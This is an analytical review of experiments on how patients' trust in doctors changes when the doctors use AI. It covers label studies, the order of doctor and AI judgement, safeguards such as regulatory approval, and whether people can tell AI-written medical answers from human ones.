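Moderate use of AI lowered the intention by 0.16 compared with saying nothing about AI, and by 0.29 compared with stating that the doctor did not use it. The main analysis combined these two comparison groups, so its result lies between the two figures. The smaller figure is more relevant to a clinic deciding whether to tell patients about its software, because its alternative is to say nothing. The larger figure is closer to the effect of believing that AI was involved, since people who read nothing about AI may assume that the doctor uses some. That assumption could explain why the intention was lower with silence than with an explicit denial. Alternatively, "no AI" may attract patients in itself,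 as "no additives" attracts shoppers.

Even the smaller figure, equivalent to 0.64 points on a five-point scale, exceeds the one from the advertisements, where diagnostic AI lowered willingness to make an appointment by 0.45. The mention of ChatGPT may have contributed to the larger effect. Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgement of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot. This objection is more specific than distrust of medical AI, because a patient could reasonably hold it and still accept software that a regulator has approved for reading retinal photographs.

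*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) also used an explicit denial as its baseline. In the study, 1,030 US adults each saw three advertisements for doctors. Some saw only doctors who used AI for diagnosis and treatment, and the rest saw only doctors whose advertisements said they never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, an effect the researchers call the "AI-use penalty". They were also less willing to make an appointment with these doctors, follow their treatment plans, travel to see them or wait for an appointment. The published statistics imply a difference of a little over half a standard deviation in willingness to make an appointment, compared with 0.40 for diagnostic AI in 2025. A larger difference would be expected from the stronger contrast, but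 averaging each person's answers over three advertisements also makes the difference look bigger by removing some of the random variation.

The penalty did not reliably depend on the doctor's age, gender or race, but it was larger among participants under 45 on every measure except the wish for a second opinion. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know AI better and are therefore more aware of its limitations. Chen and Cui's results give this explanation little support. They found much the same aversion at all ages, and people who often used AI reacted less negatively to a doctor who used it. People who said they knew a lot about AI tended to react more negatively, but this could be due to chance. Reis and colleagues had not planned the age comparison, and they tested several characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. The age difference should be replicated before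 clinics adapt their explanations to patients' age.

Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to each imagine twelve visits to a health centre, one for every combination of three providers (a doctor, a doctor with an AI system and an AI chatbot alone) and four specialties (cardiology, orthopaedics, dermatology and psychiatry). Participants rated the doctor alone highest for trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow the treatment, followed by the doctor with AI and then the chatbot. They also expected to tell the doctor with AI less about their health than the doctor alone, which could make a diagnosis worse.

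According to Riedl and colleagues, the type of provider explained more than 44% of the variance in trust. In the 2024 experiment by Reis and colleagues, the label explained only about 2% of the variance in reliability, but the two percentages are not comparable. When everyone judges every provider, the calculation leaves out stable differences between people, such as a general tendency to trust. That leaves much less variance, so the same effect accounts for a larger share of it. The 44% also includes the contrast between a doctor and a chatbot with no doctor.

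Trust was lowest in psychiatry for every provider, and the gap between psychiatry and the other specialties was widest for the doctor who used AI. Riedl and colleagues suggest that patients may expect a psychiatrist who consults a system to pay less attention to them, and attention is a large part of the treatment. This is plausible, but the extra effect was small. It explained less than 1% of the variance in trust, calculated by the same method, which tends to give high estimates.

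### Weaker results

A Dutch experiment seems to conflict with all of these. For *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (2024), Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues recruited 398 current and former patients of the university hospital in Utrecht. Some imagined being the parents of a premature baby with a possible blood infection, and others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. In both cases a doctor recommended a treatment, either alone or with the help of software that predicted the course of the illness. Participants then rated the doctor's competence, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7.

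None of the overall differences was statistically significant. For the baby, the median competence rating was 5.8 for the doctor alone and 5.6 for the doctor with software, and the median integrity ratings were 6.3 and 6.0. For arthritis, all the medians were 6.0.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the software. The case of the baby had about 92 people in each group, which gives researchers only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Zondag and colleagues used a statistical test that compares every person in one group with every person in the other, so their published results also show how often the doctor alone got the higher rating. For the baby, this happened in about 56% of pairs for competence and 58% for integrity, counting ties as half. The figure for trustworthiness in the advertisement study was also about 58%. The two studies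 therefore found effects of similar size, but mainly the larger study had enough participants to distinguish them from chance.

The arthritis case is more likely to be a true exception. The doctor alone was rated more competent in 53% of pairs, and ratings of integrity and benevolence were nearly equal. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so an effect as large as in the advertisements is barely possible, but a smaller effect or no effect fits the data better.

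In the case of the baby, women rated the doctor who used software clearly lower for competence than the doctor alone (median 5.4 against 6.0), while men's ratings showed no reliable difference. The comparison included only 94 women, and sex was one of five characteristics the researchers examined. The US experiments give little reason to expect a general sex difference, since Chen and Cui found similar aversion in men and women.

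In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) accept that the label matters but argue that the advice itself matters more. In their experiment, 1,502 US adults read health advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In two scenarios, about cholesterol and chest pain, the advice was either what most people would expect or surprising but accurate. For example, the person with chest pain was told either to go straight to the emergency room or that acid reflux was the more likely cause.

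The table gives the average ratings for these two scenarios. Credibility was rated on a scale of 1 to 5, and agreement that the person should take the advice on a scale of 1 to 4.

| | Credibility | Should take the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The argument holds for agreement but not for credibility. Surprising advice lowered agreement that the person should take it by 0.28 points, clearly more than either AI label did. But it lowered credibility by 0.34, about as much as the labels, which lowered it by 0.40 and 0.32. People also rated the AI nurse's competence 0.58 standard deviations below the human nurse's, a larger label effect than most of those in the studies by Reis and his colleagues. The experiment therefore confirms the label effect.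 It also suggests that a doctor worried about mentioning AI should worry at least as much about explaining advice that sounds wrong, especially when the danger is serious, since the effect of surprising advice was more than twice as large for chest pain as for diet.

Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of medicine, for instance because they thought they understood their own health better than most doctors do, rated the AI nurse as more competent than other people did. They tended to rate the human nurse as less competent, though this could be due to chance. The average effect of a label can therefore hide some people who react in the opposite way. But sceptics did not rate ChatGPT more highly, so a general preference for machines over medical authority cannot fully explain their ratings.

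### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from differences in their baselines, sample sizes and measures of effect. Differences in participants, comparisons, context and stakes might account for the rest.

Most participants came from paid online panels, while the Utrecht participants had been patients at the hospital. But experience of illness does not seem to remove the penalty. In the study by Riedl and colleagues, 60% of participants described themselves as chronically ill, and the doctor with AI still did much worse than the doctor alone. Knowing the doctor may matter more. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants in group discussions generally said that AI would not change their opinion of their own doctor, which some had formed over many years. None of the label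 experiments tested this, because every doctor in them was a stranger.

An effect can look larger when the same person judges every version. Someone who judges a doctor, then a doctor with AI, then a chatbot can easily guess what the study is testing, and may rate the three further apart than she would if she saw only one. This could explain part of the difference between the results of Riedl and colleagues and those of the other studies. It cannot explain why the advertisements produced a clear effect and the arthritis case did not, because each person in those two studies saw either AI or no AI.

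A more promising explanation is the context in which AI is mentioned. An advertisement contains few facts about a doctor, so a reader may wonder why it mentions AI and what that reveals about the doctor. It also leaves out what the AI contributed and when, which Schaffernak and colleagues varied deliberately. The Utrecht participants read a realistic consultation in which the software had a clear purpose, such as predicting an infection in time to treat it. In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023), a computer always recommended a test to rule out serious disease, and people were more satisfied when the doctor followed its advice. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an online therapy session in which an AI's second opinion made the doctor more credible if it agreed with him and raised doubts if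 it did not. When people can see what the AI did, they may judge the doctor by that instead of by the mere use of AI.

The result for administrative AI supports this explanation, since merely mentioning AI lowered trust even when it had no part in the medical care. Reis and colleagues also expect AI to matter less in practice, where patients know more about their doctors. But participants in the 2024 experiment judged complete answers and still rated those with an AI label lower, so more information does not always remove the effect. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by showing everyone the same statement about AI and varying how much else they learned about the doctor.

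Several experiments also removed people who could not remember the label. Landrum and colleagues dismissed them during the survey, and Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people from their second experiment. Removing them is sensible for measuring how people respond to a label they have noticed, but patients in a clinic may not notice a sentence about software among more urgent news. In the 2026 study of advertisements, including the 14% of people who failed such checks made almost no difference to the results, perhaps because each advertisement stayed on the screen for 20 seconds before the questions appeared.

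Finally, the medical situations were imaginary, so participants could rate a doctor lower without consequences. A real patient who refuses a doctor's advice may have to find another doctor and wait weeks for an appointment. Real danger might also make people more cautious about AI, but the evidence is mixed. Zondag and colleagues found signs of a penalty only in the life-threatening case, while Landrum and colleagues found that the label mattered about as much for diet as for chest pain.

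The few measures of behaviour also conflict. The AI label did not reduce the number of people who saved a link to the advice platform. But *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that offered people a free diagnosis of stress. When told that a human would make the diagnosis, 40% enrolled, compared with 26% when told that a computer would, with the same stated accuracy. Enrolling is a bigger commitment than saving a link, which suggests that the reluctance is not confined to questionnaires. However, the computer in that experiment replaced the human altogether, so the result doesn't show how many patients would turn down an appointment because their doctor uses AI.

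## Experiments that change how the doctor uses AI

Most of the label experiments told people that a doctor used AI, but not how. Other experiments vary how the doctor uses it. The software might only mark spots on a photograph or also propose a diagnosis, and the doctor might look at its output immediately or only after reaching his own conclusion. These differences can affect the quality of the diagnosis, so patients have better reason to react to them than to a label alone.

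### Marking the photograph or naming the disease

In the first of two experiments, Schaffernak and colleagues asked 489 people in Germany to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations: a screening for diabetic retinopathy, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from retinal images, and a follow-up visit for glaucoma. The doctor used no AI for one group, AI that highlighted images (descriptive support) for another, and AI that also proposed a diagnosis (diagnostic support) for the third.

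Each participant read four consultations with the same use of AI, so nobody could compare the versions. The doctor was always a stranger, and the text never included the software's conclusion. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | Descriptive support | Diagnostic support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the decision | 5.28 | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Provider's trustworthiness | 5.33 | 5.40 | 4.93 |
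| Uniqueness neglect (high is bad) | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.55 | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Software that only highlighted features did not reduce trust in the doctor. When the software also proposed a diagnosis, people trusted the decision and the doctor less and were more likely to think he would overlook their circumstances. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance.

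Trust in the decision was about 0.4 standard deviations lower with diagnostic than with descriptive support. This estimate is calculated from the published statistics and assumes equal group sizes. The difference is slightly larger than the effect of mentioning diagnostic AI in an advertisement, but averaging each person's ratings over four consultations makes an effect look larger. Even with diagnostic support, the average rating for uniqueness neglect was below the midpoint of 4, meaning that people tended to disagree that the doctor would overlook what made them unique.

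Longoni and colleagues found that resistance disappeared when an AI only supported a doctor. These results suggest that "support" is too broad a category, because patients may accept an AI's help with seeing but not with drawing conclusions. But in the advertisements that Reis and colleagues tested, the AI's purpose made no reliable difference, perhaps because readers could not see how much of the interpretation the doctor still did.

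Participants' written comments suggest why a diagnosis proposed by AI bothered them. Many thought a diagnosis requires a view of the whole patient, which they expected from a doctor but not from software. They also feared that a wrong suggestion would mislead the doctor. One imagined a stressed doctor passing on the AI's recommendation just to get through the day's work. As a remedy, several proposed that the doctor record his own diagnosis before seeing the software's.

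### When the doctor judges first

Schaffernak and colleagues tested this remedy in a second experiment with 570 people. Four groups read about a doctor who used AI. The software again either only highlighted features or also proposed a diagnosis, and the doctor either reviewed the images and the software's output together or first assessed the images himself. A fifth group read about a doctor who did not use AI.

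The researchers were looking for an interaction, which means that the effect of one thing depends on another. Here, the harm done by a proposed diagnosis might depend on whether the doctor had already judged for himself. Their published estimates for trust in the decision fit into one formula:

trust = 5.51 − 0.64 × diagnostic + 0.03 × first + 0.46 × diagnostic × first

"Diagnostic" is 1 if the software proposed a diagnosis and 0 if it only highlighted features. "First" is 1 if the doctor judged first and 0 if not. Filling in the four combinations of these values gives the average trust in each group.

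| | Doctor sees images and output together | Doctor judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Software highlights features | 5.51 | 5.51 + 0.03 = 5.54 |
| Software also proposes a diagnosis | 5.51 − 0.64 = 4.87 | 5.51 − 0.64 + 0.03 + 0.46 = 5.36 |

A proposed diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points when the doctor saw everything together, but by only 0.18 when he judged first. The interaction, 0.46, is the difference between these two drops. Without the interaction, the last group would have averaged 4.90, and judging first would have made almost no difference with either kind of software.

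When the software proposed a diagnosis, having the doctor judge first raised trust by 0.03 + 0.46 = 0.49 points. The figure of 0.03 alone applies only to software that highlights features, which proposes no diagnosis that could sway the doctor, so it can't be generalised to mean that the order does not matter.

Schaffernak and colleagues concluded that having the doctor judge first eliminated the aversion to diagnostic support, but "reduced" would be safer. The remaining gap of 0.18 points could be due to chance, but its margin of error is about 0.24 points, so a true gap of 0.4 would also fit the data.

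Uniqueness neglect followed the same pattern, averaging 3.46 when the doctor saw the AI's proposed diagnosis together with the images and 3.07 when the doctor judged first. The order did not make the software better at considering a patient's circumstances. Patients' fear of being overlooked therefore seems to depend partly on whether the doctor formed an independent view, which the original theory of uniqueness neglect did not address.

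The doctor without AI had an average trust score of 5.17, reliably lower than the doctor whose software highlighted features, regardless of the order in which that doctor worked. In the first experiment, this difference was only 0.09 points and could have been due to chance, so it is too early to say that such software increases trust in a doctor. Only the doctor who looked at the images and a proposed diagnosis together was trusted less than the doctor without AI.

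The doctor who judged first also told the patient his assessment before reviewing the AI's output. To check that participants had understood the order, the researchers asked whether he had done this. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of judging first from the effect of telling the patient. An ophthalmologist who silently reaches a diagnosis before opening the software may gain no trust by it, because the patient has no way to know.

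The procedure also has drawbacks. Reading the images twice takes time, and hospitals often buy such software to save time. Schaffernak and colleagues add that a doctor who has committed to an opinion aloud may be reluctant to reveal that the software disagrees.

### Who took part and who was left out

The participants in both experiments were about 25 years old on average, about 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time at German universities. Retinopathy and glaucoma mainly affect older people, who may feel differently about software and about being told what a doctor has decided.

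The researchers also removed respondents who misremembered the AI's role, 95 of 625 in the first experiment and 189 of 850 in the second. The second figure includes people who got the order wrong. Removing respondents this way can distort a comparison. For example, if people overlook a proposed diagnosis more often than they overlook its absence, the groups that remain may differ in how carefully they read.

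When the researchers included these people in the analysis again, the effects on trust remained in both experiments. The effect on uniqueness neglect remained in the second experiment but was no longer reliable in the first. The evidence that a proposed diagnosis makes care feel less personal is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers trust.

Willingness to follow the advice changed little. The clearest drop came in the second experiment, where willingness averaged 5.89 when the doctor's software only highlighted features and 5.38 when the doctor saw a proposed diagnosis together with the images. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that every consultation ended with a worrying finding and advice to act, and people may follow such advice just to be safe. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences.

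### A doctor who hands over the decision

In the German experiments, the doctor always made the final decision. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) included a case in which the doctor in effect gave up that decision. The researchers asked 2,790 people in China to imagine consulting Dr. Zhang, a family doctor with 15 years of experience, about a persistent headache. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to continue being treated by him.

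Dr. Zhang used either a general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, or one described as medical. At low involvement, the AI helped with the records and he made the decision. At medium involvement, it suggested a diagnosis, which he said he needed to confirm. At high involvement, he said he had decided to follow the AI's plan completely.

| | General-purpose AI | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low: AI helps with the records | 5.24 | 5.58 |
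| Medium: AI suggests, doctor checks | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| High: doctor follows the AI's plan | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Average willingness fell slightly from low to medium AI involvement, by 0.05 points for the general-purpose AI and 0.20 for the medical one. It fell much more from medium to high involvement, by 1.03 and 0.72 points respectively, although the paper's summary describes a steady decline.

At that last step, the AI determines more of the treatment and the doctor also stops checking it. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a response to the intensity of AI, but participants may have objected mainly to a doctor who no longer used his own judgement. To tell these explanations apart, the experiment would have needed a version in which the AI drafted the whole plan and Dr. Zhang examined each part before adopting it.

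An American study suggests that whether a doctor defers to AI matters more than how much he uses it. Chen and Cui described a doctor as using AI either moderately or extensively, without implying that he deferred to it, and the intention to seek his help differed by only 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale between the two descriptions. The comparison across studies is loose because their countries, wording and questions differed.

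Participants were most willing to stay with Dr. Zhang when he used no AI (5.94). But he also said then that he would rely solely on his own experience and manual review, so his explicit denial of AI use may explain some of the gap, as in some of the label experiments.

Participants preferred the medical AI to the general-purpose one by about a third of a point on average. The paper's text gives a smaller difference that could be due to chance, but its results table agrees with the group averages. Unlike the general-purpose AI, the medical AI flagged abnormal indicators, cited guidelines or drew on authoritative databases, so people may have valued these features more than the word "medical". The medical AI did not clearly soften the effect of greater AI involvement.

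Opinions also became more divided as the doctor gave up more control. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.15 for the doctor without AI and 1.90 for the doctor who followed a general-purpose AI completely. The latter's average rating of 4.16 was still just above the neutral midpoint, so many people would apparently have stayed with him.

Jiang and colleagues call their study a national survey, but they recruited participants by letting people pass the link on to others. Participants were about 30 years old on average, and 83% had a university degree. Recruitment alone is unlikely to explain the large drop at high involvement, but the size of the drop could be quite different among older rural patients.

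### When the doctor and the software disagree

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) found that participants did not trust a doctor more for overruling the software, even though doing so shows that he is not simply copying it. The 1,606 US participants imagined having a scan for lung cancer and received a report from a radiologist alone or from a radiologist and an AI. When the two disagreed, one estimated a 1–2% risk of cancer and advised another scan in six months, while the other estimated 5–15% and advised more tests immediately.

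| | Radiologist alone | AI agrees | Radiologist advises more testing than AI | Radiologist advises less testing than AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.63 | 4.01 |
| Chose the test the radiologist advised | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | 7.45 | 7.55 | 7.58 | 6.82 |

Agreement from the AI neither helped nor harmed the radiologist, even though the AI gave its own estimate of the risk instead of only highlighting features. The report listed the two readings separately, which may have made the AI look like a second reader rather than an influence on the first. This fits the German finding that a diagnosis proposed by AI does less harm when the doctor has also made their own diagnosis.

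Participants penalised only the radiologist who advised less testing than the AI. The share who would follow that advice fell by about 15 percentage points, a much clearer effect than in the German experiments, where the advice was always to act. How doctors use AI may therefore affect what patients say they will do mainly when the doctor advises waiting.

It is less certain that the AI was responsible. Anyone who learns that a competent source puts the risk of cancer at 5–15% has a reason to want more tests, whether the source is a program or another doctor. The experiment did not test what happens when a second radiologist disagrees, so it cannot show that patients object specifically to a doctor overruling an AI.

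Patients' reactions also depended on their general attitudes to treatment. People who usually want everything possible done, about 40% of the sample, objected most to the radiologist who advised waiting. Those who prefer to avoid treatment objected to the radiologist who advised more testing than the AI did, but they did not view the one who advised less testing more favourably.

*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the online therapy sessions mentioned earlier, in which people talked to the doctor instead of reading about him. The researchers invited 135 US adults to discuss stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. They used a chatbot because real doctors could not have given everyone a consistent session. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. He then offered a second opinion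 from an AI called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with his recommendation.

Disagreement made the medical situation seem more uncertain, and people who felt this uncertainty trusted Dr. Alex less. According to the paper's abstract, agreement made his recommendation more credible but also made him seem lazier. In Penn State's account of the study, Tutella instead attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement, so it is unclear which of the two caused it.

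Dr. Alex gave his own recommendation before consulting the AI, the order that had reassured the German participants. If agreement with the AI did make him look lazy, judging first does not fully protect a doctor from that impression, because a patient may wonder why a doctor who already knows the answer needs to consult an AI. But the sample was small, and the effects depended on how human Dr. Alex seemed, which the researchers did not assign at random. The much larger lung experiment found no gain from agreement.

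The researchers' advice to doctors also differs. Cheng Chen suggested communicating a disagreement with the AI indirectly, for example by saying that one of the tools had highlighted a few points worth exploring. This might preserve trust, but partly because the patient doesn't learn that the AI's conclusion differed from the doctor's. S. Shyam Sundar recommended pointing out the disagreement and explaining it, for instance by saying that the AI was trained mostly on data from white, Western patients. The patient can then judge the explanation for herself.

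Patients may discover on their own that an AI disagrees with their doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) examines people who had consulted an AI themselves. Those who thought its assessment matched their doctor's tended to trust the doctor more, though this may be partly because people who already trust their doctor are quicker to see agreement. When the two assessments differed, which was uncommon, most people asked for clarification or saw another doctor, and few sided with the AI.

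### Weighing a doctor's presence against other safeguards

Having a doctor check the AI is only one way to guard against its errors. For example, a regulator can test the software before anyone uses it, or a hospital can monitor it. Bracic and colleagues compared such safeguards in a conjoint experiment, the method Longoni and colleagues had used to compare human and robotic providers.

In one experiment, 3,000 US adults imagined having a rash and going to a medical facility, where a booth photographed it and an AI made an initial diagnosis. They were then shown six pairs of possible visits and chose one from each pair. In one pair, the first visit had an AI that was better than a specialist, a clinician in the room and a certificate from the local hospital, but the AI had been trained mainly on data from white, male and wealthy people. The second had no clinician, but its AI was about as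 good as a general practitioner and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The participants judged 36,000 visits altogether, and a computer set every feature of each visit at random. Visits with and without a clinician therefore had, on average, equally good software and equally many approvals. The difference in how often people chose them, 18.4 percentage points, is the average effect of the clinician. This effect couldn't be measured from a single choice, because someone could pick a visit for any of several reasons.

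This effect implies that people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without, since they chose one visit from each pair and about half of the visits had a clinician. The table ranks all the features that had a reliable effect.

| Feature | Compared with | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
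| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information on the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | Not certified by it | +11.1 |
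| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified by it | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues concluded that performance was the most important factor. As in that earlier study, the ranking depends on the options offered. The 32.5-point difference is between the best AI and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly use. Improving an AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than adding a clinician does. If a hospital's software already performs reasonably well, having a clinician involved may matter more to patients than improving the software further.

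The average effect of a clinician's presence can also hide differences that depend on how good the AI is. If patients want a clinician mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, her presence should matter more when the AI is poor than when it is better than a specialist. If they want someone to talk to, her presence should matter about equally in both cases. The published averages do not show which explanation is right, and the descriptions mentioned only that a clinician was present during the visit, not that she checked the diagnosis.

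People objected no more to AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy patients than to AI whose training data was not disclosed. They may have assumed the worst when they had no information, or they may not have seen how unbalanced data could affect the diagnosis of a rash.

Every visit involved AI, so the experiment shows which safeguards people prefer but not how many would avoid AI altogether. Bracic and colleagues also acknowledge that patients rarely receive such information in real clinics. A doctor's recommendation may sometimes substitute for it. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, the odds of choosing the AI clinic were 25% higher when the family doctor said he had long recommended it to all his patients.

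### What a label on the device could say

Patients use some medical AI themselves, for example on a smartwatch. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) studied labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots. They showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels and asked which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table gives the average effects in percentage points.

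| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Results verified by the patient's own provider | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data shared only with consent, rather than unless the patient objects | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
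| External rather than internal testing | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety audits | +0.1 | +0.7 |

A regulator's approval ranked first for trust, and a check by the patient's own provider ranked first for use. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is tentative. The provider's check had a similar effect to the clinician in the rash experiment, although the device and the question were different.

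Participants also rated four labels one at a time. Mentioning the provider's check raised the odds of a stronger intention to use the device by 47% and lowered the odds of a stronger wish for a second opinion by 25%. High accuracy increased trust in the device's results, but mentioning the check had no clear effect on it. Patients may see the check as protection against the device's errors rather than as evidence that the device makes few. However, the analysis controlled for how credible participants found the label. Mentioning the check made the label more credible, so this control could hide part of its effect on trust.

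The provider's check increased trust most among people aged 55 or over, by 23.4 points, compared with 15.3 among those under 35 and 10.3 among those aged 35 to 54. Zhu and colleagues tested many such differences, so this one needs confirmation. If it holds, the young participants in the German experiments may have cared less about the doctor's independent judgement than typical eye patients, who are older, would.

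Explaining a diagnosis, like giving accuracy figures, can make an AI more convincing. Liu, Wang and Peng (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Doctors’ Information Quality on Patients’ Intentions*, asked 240 people to judge an AI that diagnosed without a doctor. Supporting the diagnosis with symptoms and causes raised ratings of the AI's expertise by 1.13 points, compared with 0.39 for more detailed information about its accuracy. Such support is useful to a doctor who has to explain a result, but it can also make a wrong diagnosis persuasive.

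### What patients infer from the doctor's conduct

Patients can seldom check a diagnosis, but they can notice how a doctor reaches it, most clearly whether the doctor or the AI seems to have decided. Dr. Zhang lost far more support when he adopted the AI's plan than when he consulted its suggestion, even though he was the experienced doctor responsible for the treatment in both cases. People may take complete deference to the AI as a sign that he is less competent or attentive than his experience suggests, or that nobody would catch a mistake.

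People also consider whether a doctor forms an opinion before seeing the AI's advice, because a doctor who has done so seems harder to mislead. Schaffernak and colleagues cite an experiment in which laypeople judged a physician in an imaginary malpractice case who had disagreed with correct AI advice. They penalised him more if he had read the scan only once, after seeing the advice, than if he had read it alone first and then again with the AI. The order affected how people judged his mistake as well as how far they would trust him beforehand.

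Checks matter too, and people gave weight to those by regulators and hospitals as well as doctors. Verification by a provider and approval by a regulator both made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. The provider's verification may have had this effect because a doctor checks the patient's own result, whereas an approval covers the software in general. But no experiment has compared the two while making clear that only the doctor had looked at the patient's case.

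*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) compared a doctor working alone, a doctor using a conventional risk calculator and a doctor using AI. Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. However, they preferred decisions that drew on the calculator, and were more willing to act on them than on decisions that drew on AI. The doctor made the final decision with either tool, so participants probably distrusted AI itself to some extent, not only how the doctor used it.

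The signs of how a doctor uses AI can also mislead patients. A doctor might announce his own diagnosis and then change it whenever the software disagrees. Whether doctors actually rely too much on AI is a separate question. The ophthalmologist could tell his patient, "I can see early damage here, and now I'll check whether the software has marked anything I missed." She would then know that he makes the decision and that he looks for damage himself before using the software as a check, provided that he really works this way.

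## Tests with real AI and human answers: can people tell them apart?

The label experiments used the same advice under every label, so they could not show how patients respond to what an AI writes. Other researchers have collected real answers from doctors and AI systems and shown them to people with no label, a true label or a false one.

Suppose the woman from the eye clinic sends a message asking how she should change her diet. Either her doctor or an AI could write the reply, and the clinic could attribute it to either of them, which makes four combinations. Comparing the two replies under the same label shows the effect of the content, and comparing the two labels on the same reply shows the effect of her belief about who wrote it. If every label were true, researchers could not tell whether she disliked an AI's reply because of the writing or because she believed a machine wrote it.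 The four combinations also show whether the effects interact, for example whether she minds an AI label more when the reply already sounds mechanical.

Researchers can also show people unlabelled answers and ask them to guess whether a person or an AI wrote each one. Unless patients can recognise AI writing, their belief about who wrote an answer depends on what the clinic tells them and what they assume.

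### Guessing who wrote an answer

*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) reports an early test from January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers took ten questions that patients had sent to one doctor, asked ChatGPT for replies about as long as the doctor's, and removed any advice to consult a health care provider. Each of 392 US adults then read the ten questions, five with the doctor's reply and five with ChatGPT's, and guessed who wrote each reply. They knew the split was even and could earn up to $3 extra for correct guesses. On average they were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random, but accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% across questions.

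Participants recognised ChatGPT's replies (65.5%) almost exactly as often as the doctor's (65.1%). This mostly follows from the even split of five replies each, although Nov and colleagues call it notable. Someone who labels five replies as AI and wrongly includes two of the doctor's must have missed two of ChatGPT's.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024 preprint, later published in a journal) found no sign in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* that people could tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They took doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. Then 98 people each read ten answers and guessed the source of each. They guessed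 correctly for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones. With roughly 300 guesses for each kind of answer, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so all three results are consistent with guessing at random.

People did not realise how badly they were doing. Their confidence averaged between about 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. A patient's certainty that her own doctor wrote a message may therefore be very weak evidence of who did.

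Two-thirds of the answers in the pool came from AI, so someone could have been right about two-thirds of the time by labelling every answer "AI". A better measure of skill is how much more often people label AI text "AI" than they do human text. The table gives this difference for four tests, including two with physicians as judges. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, two physicians sorted 60 clinical notes, half written by the model GatorTronGPT. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, physicians judged answers to questions about radiation treatment for cancer.

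| | AI text called AI | Human text called AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and one doctor's replies, lay readers | 65.5% | 34.9% | 31 |
| HealthTap questions, high-accuracy AI, lay readers | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| HealthTap questions, low-accuracy AI, lay readers | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Clinical notes, two physicians | 36.7% | 38.3% | −2 |
| Radiation oncology answers, physicians | 72% | 22% | 50 |

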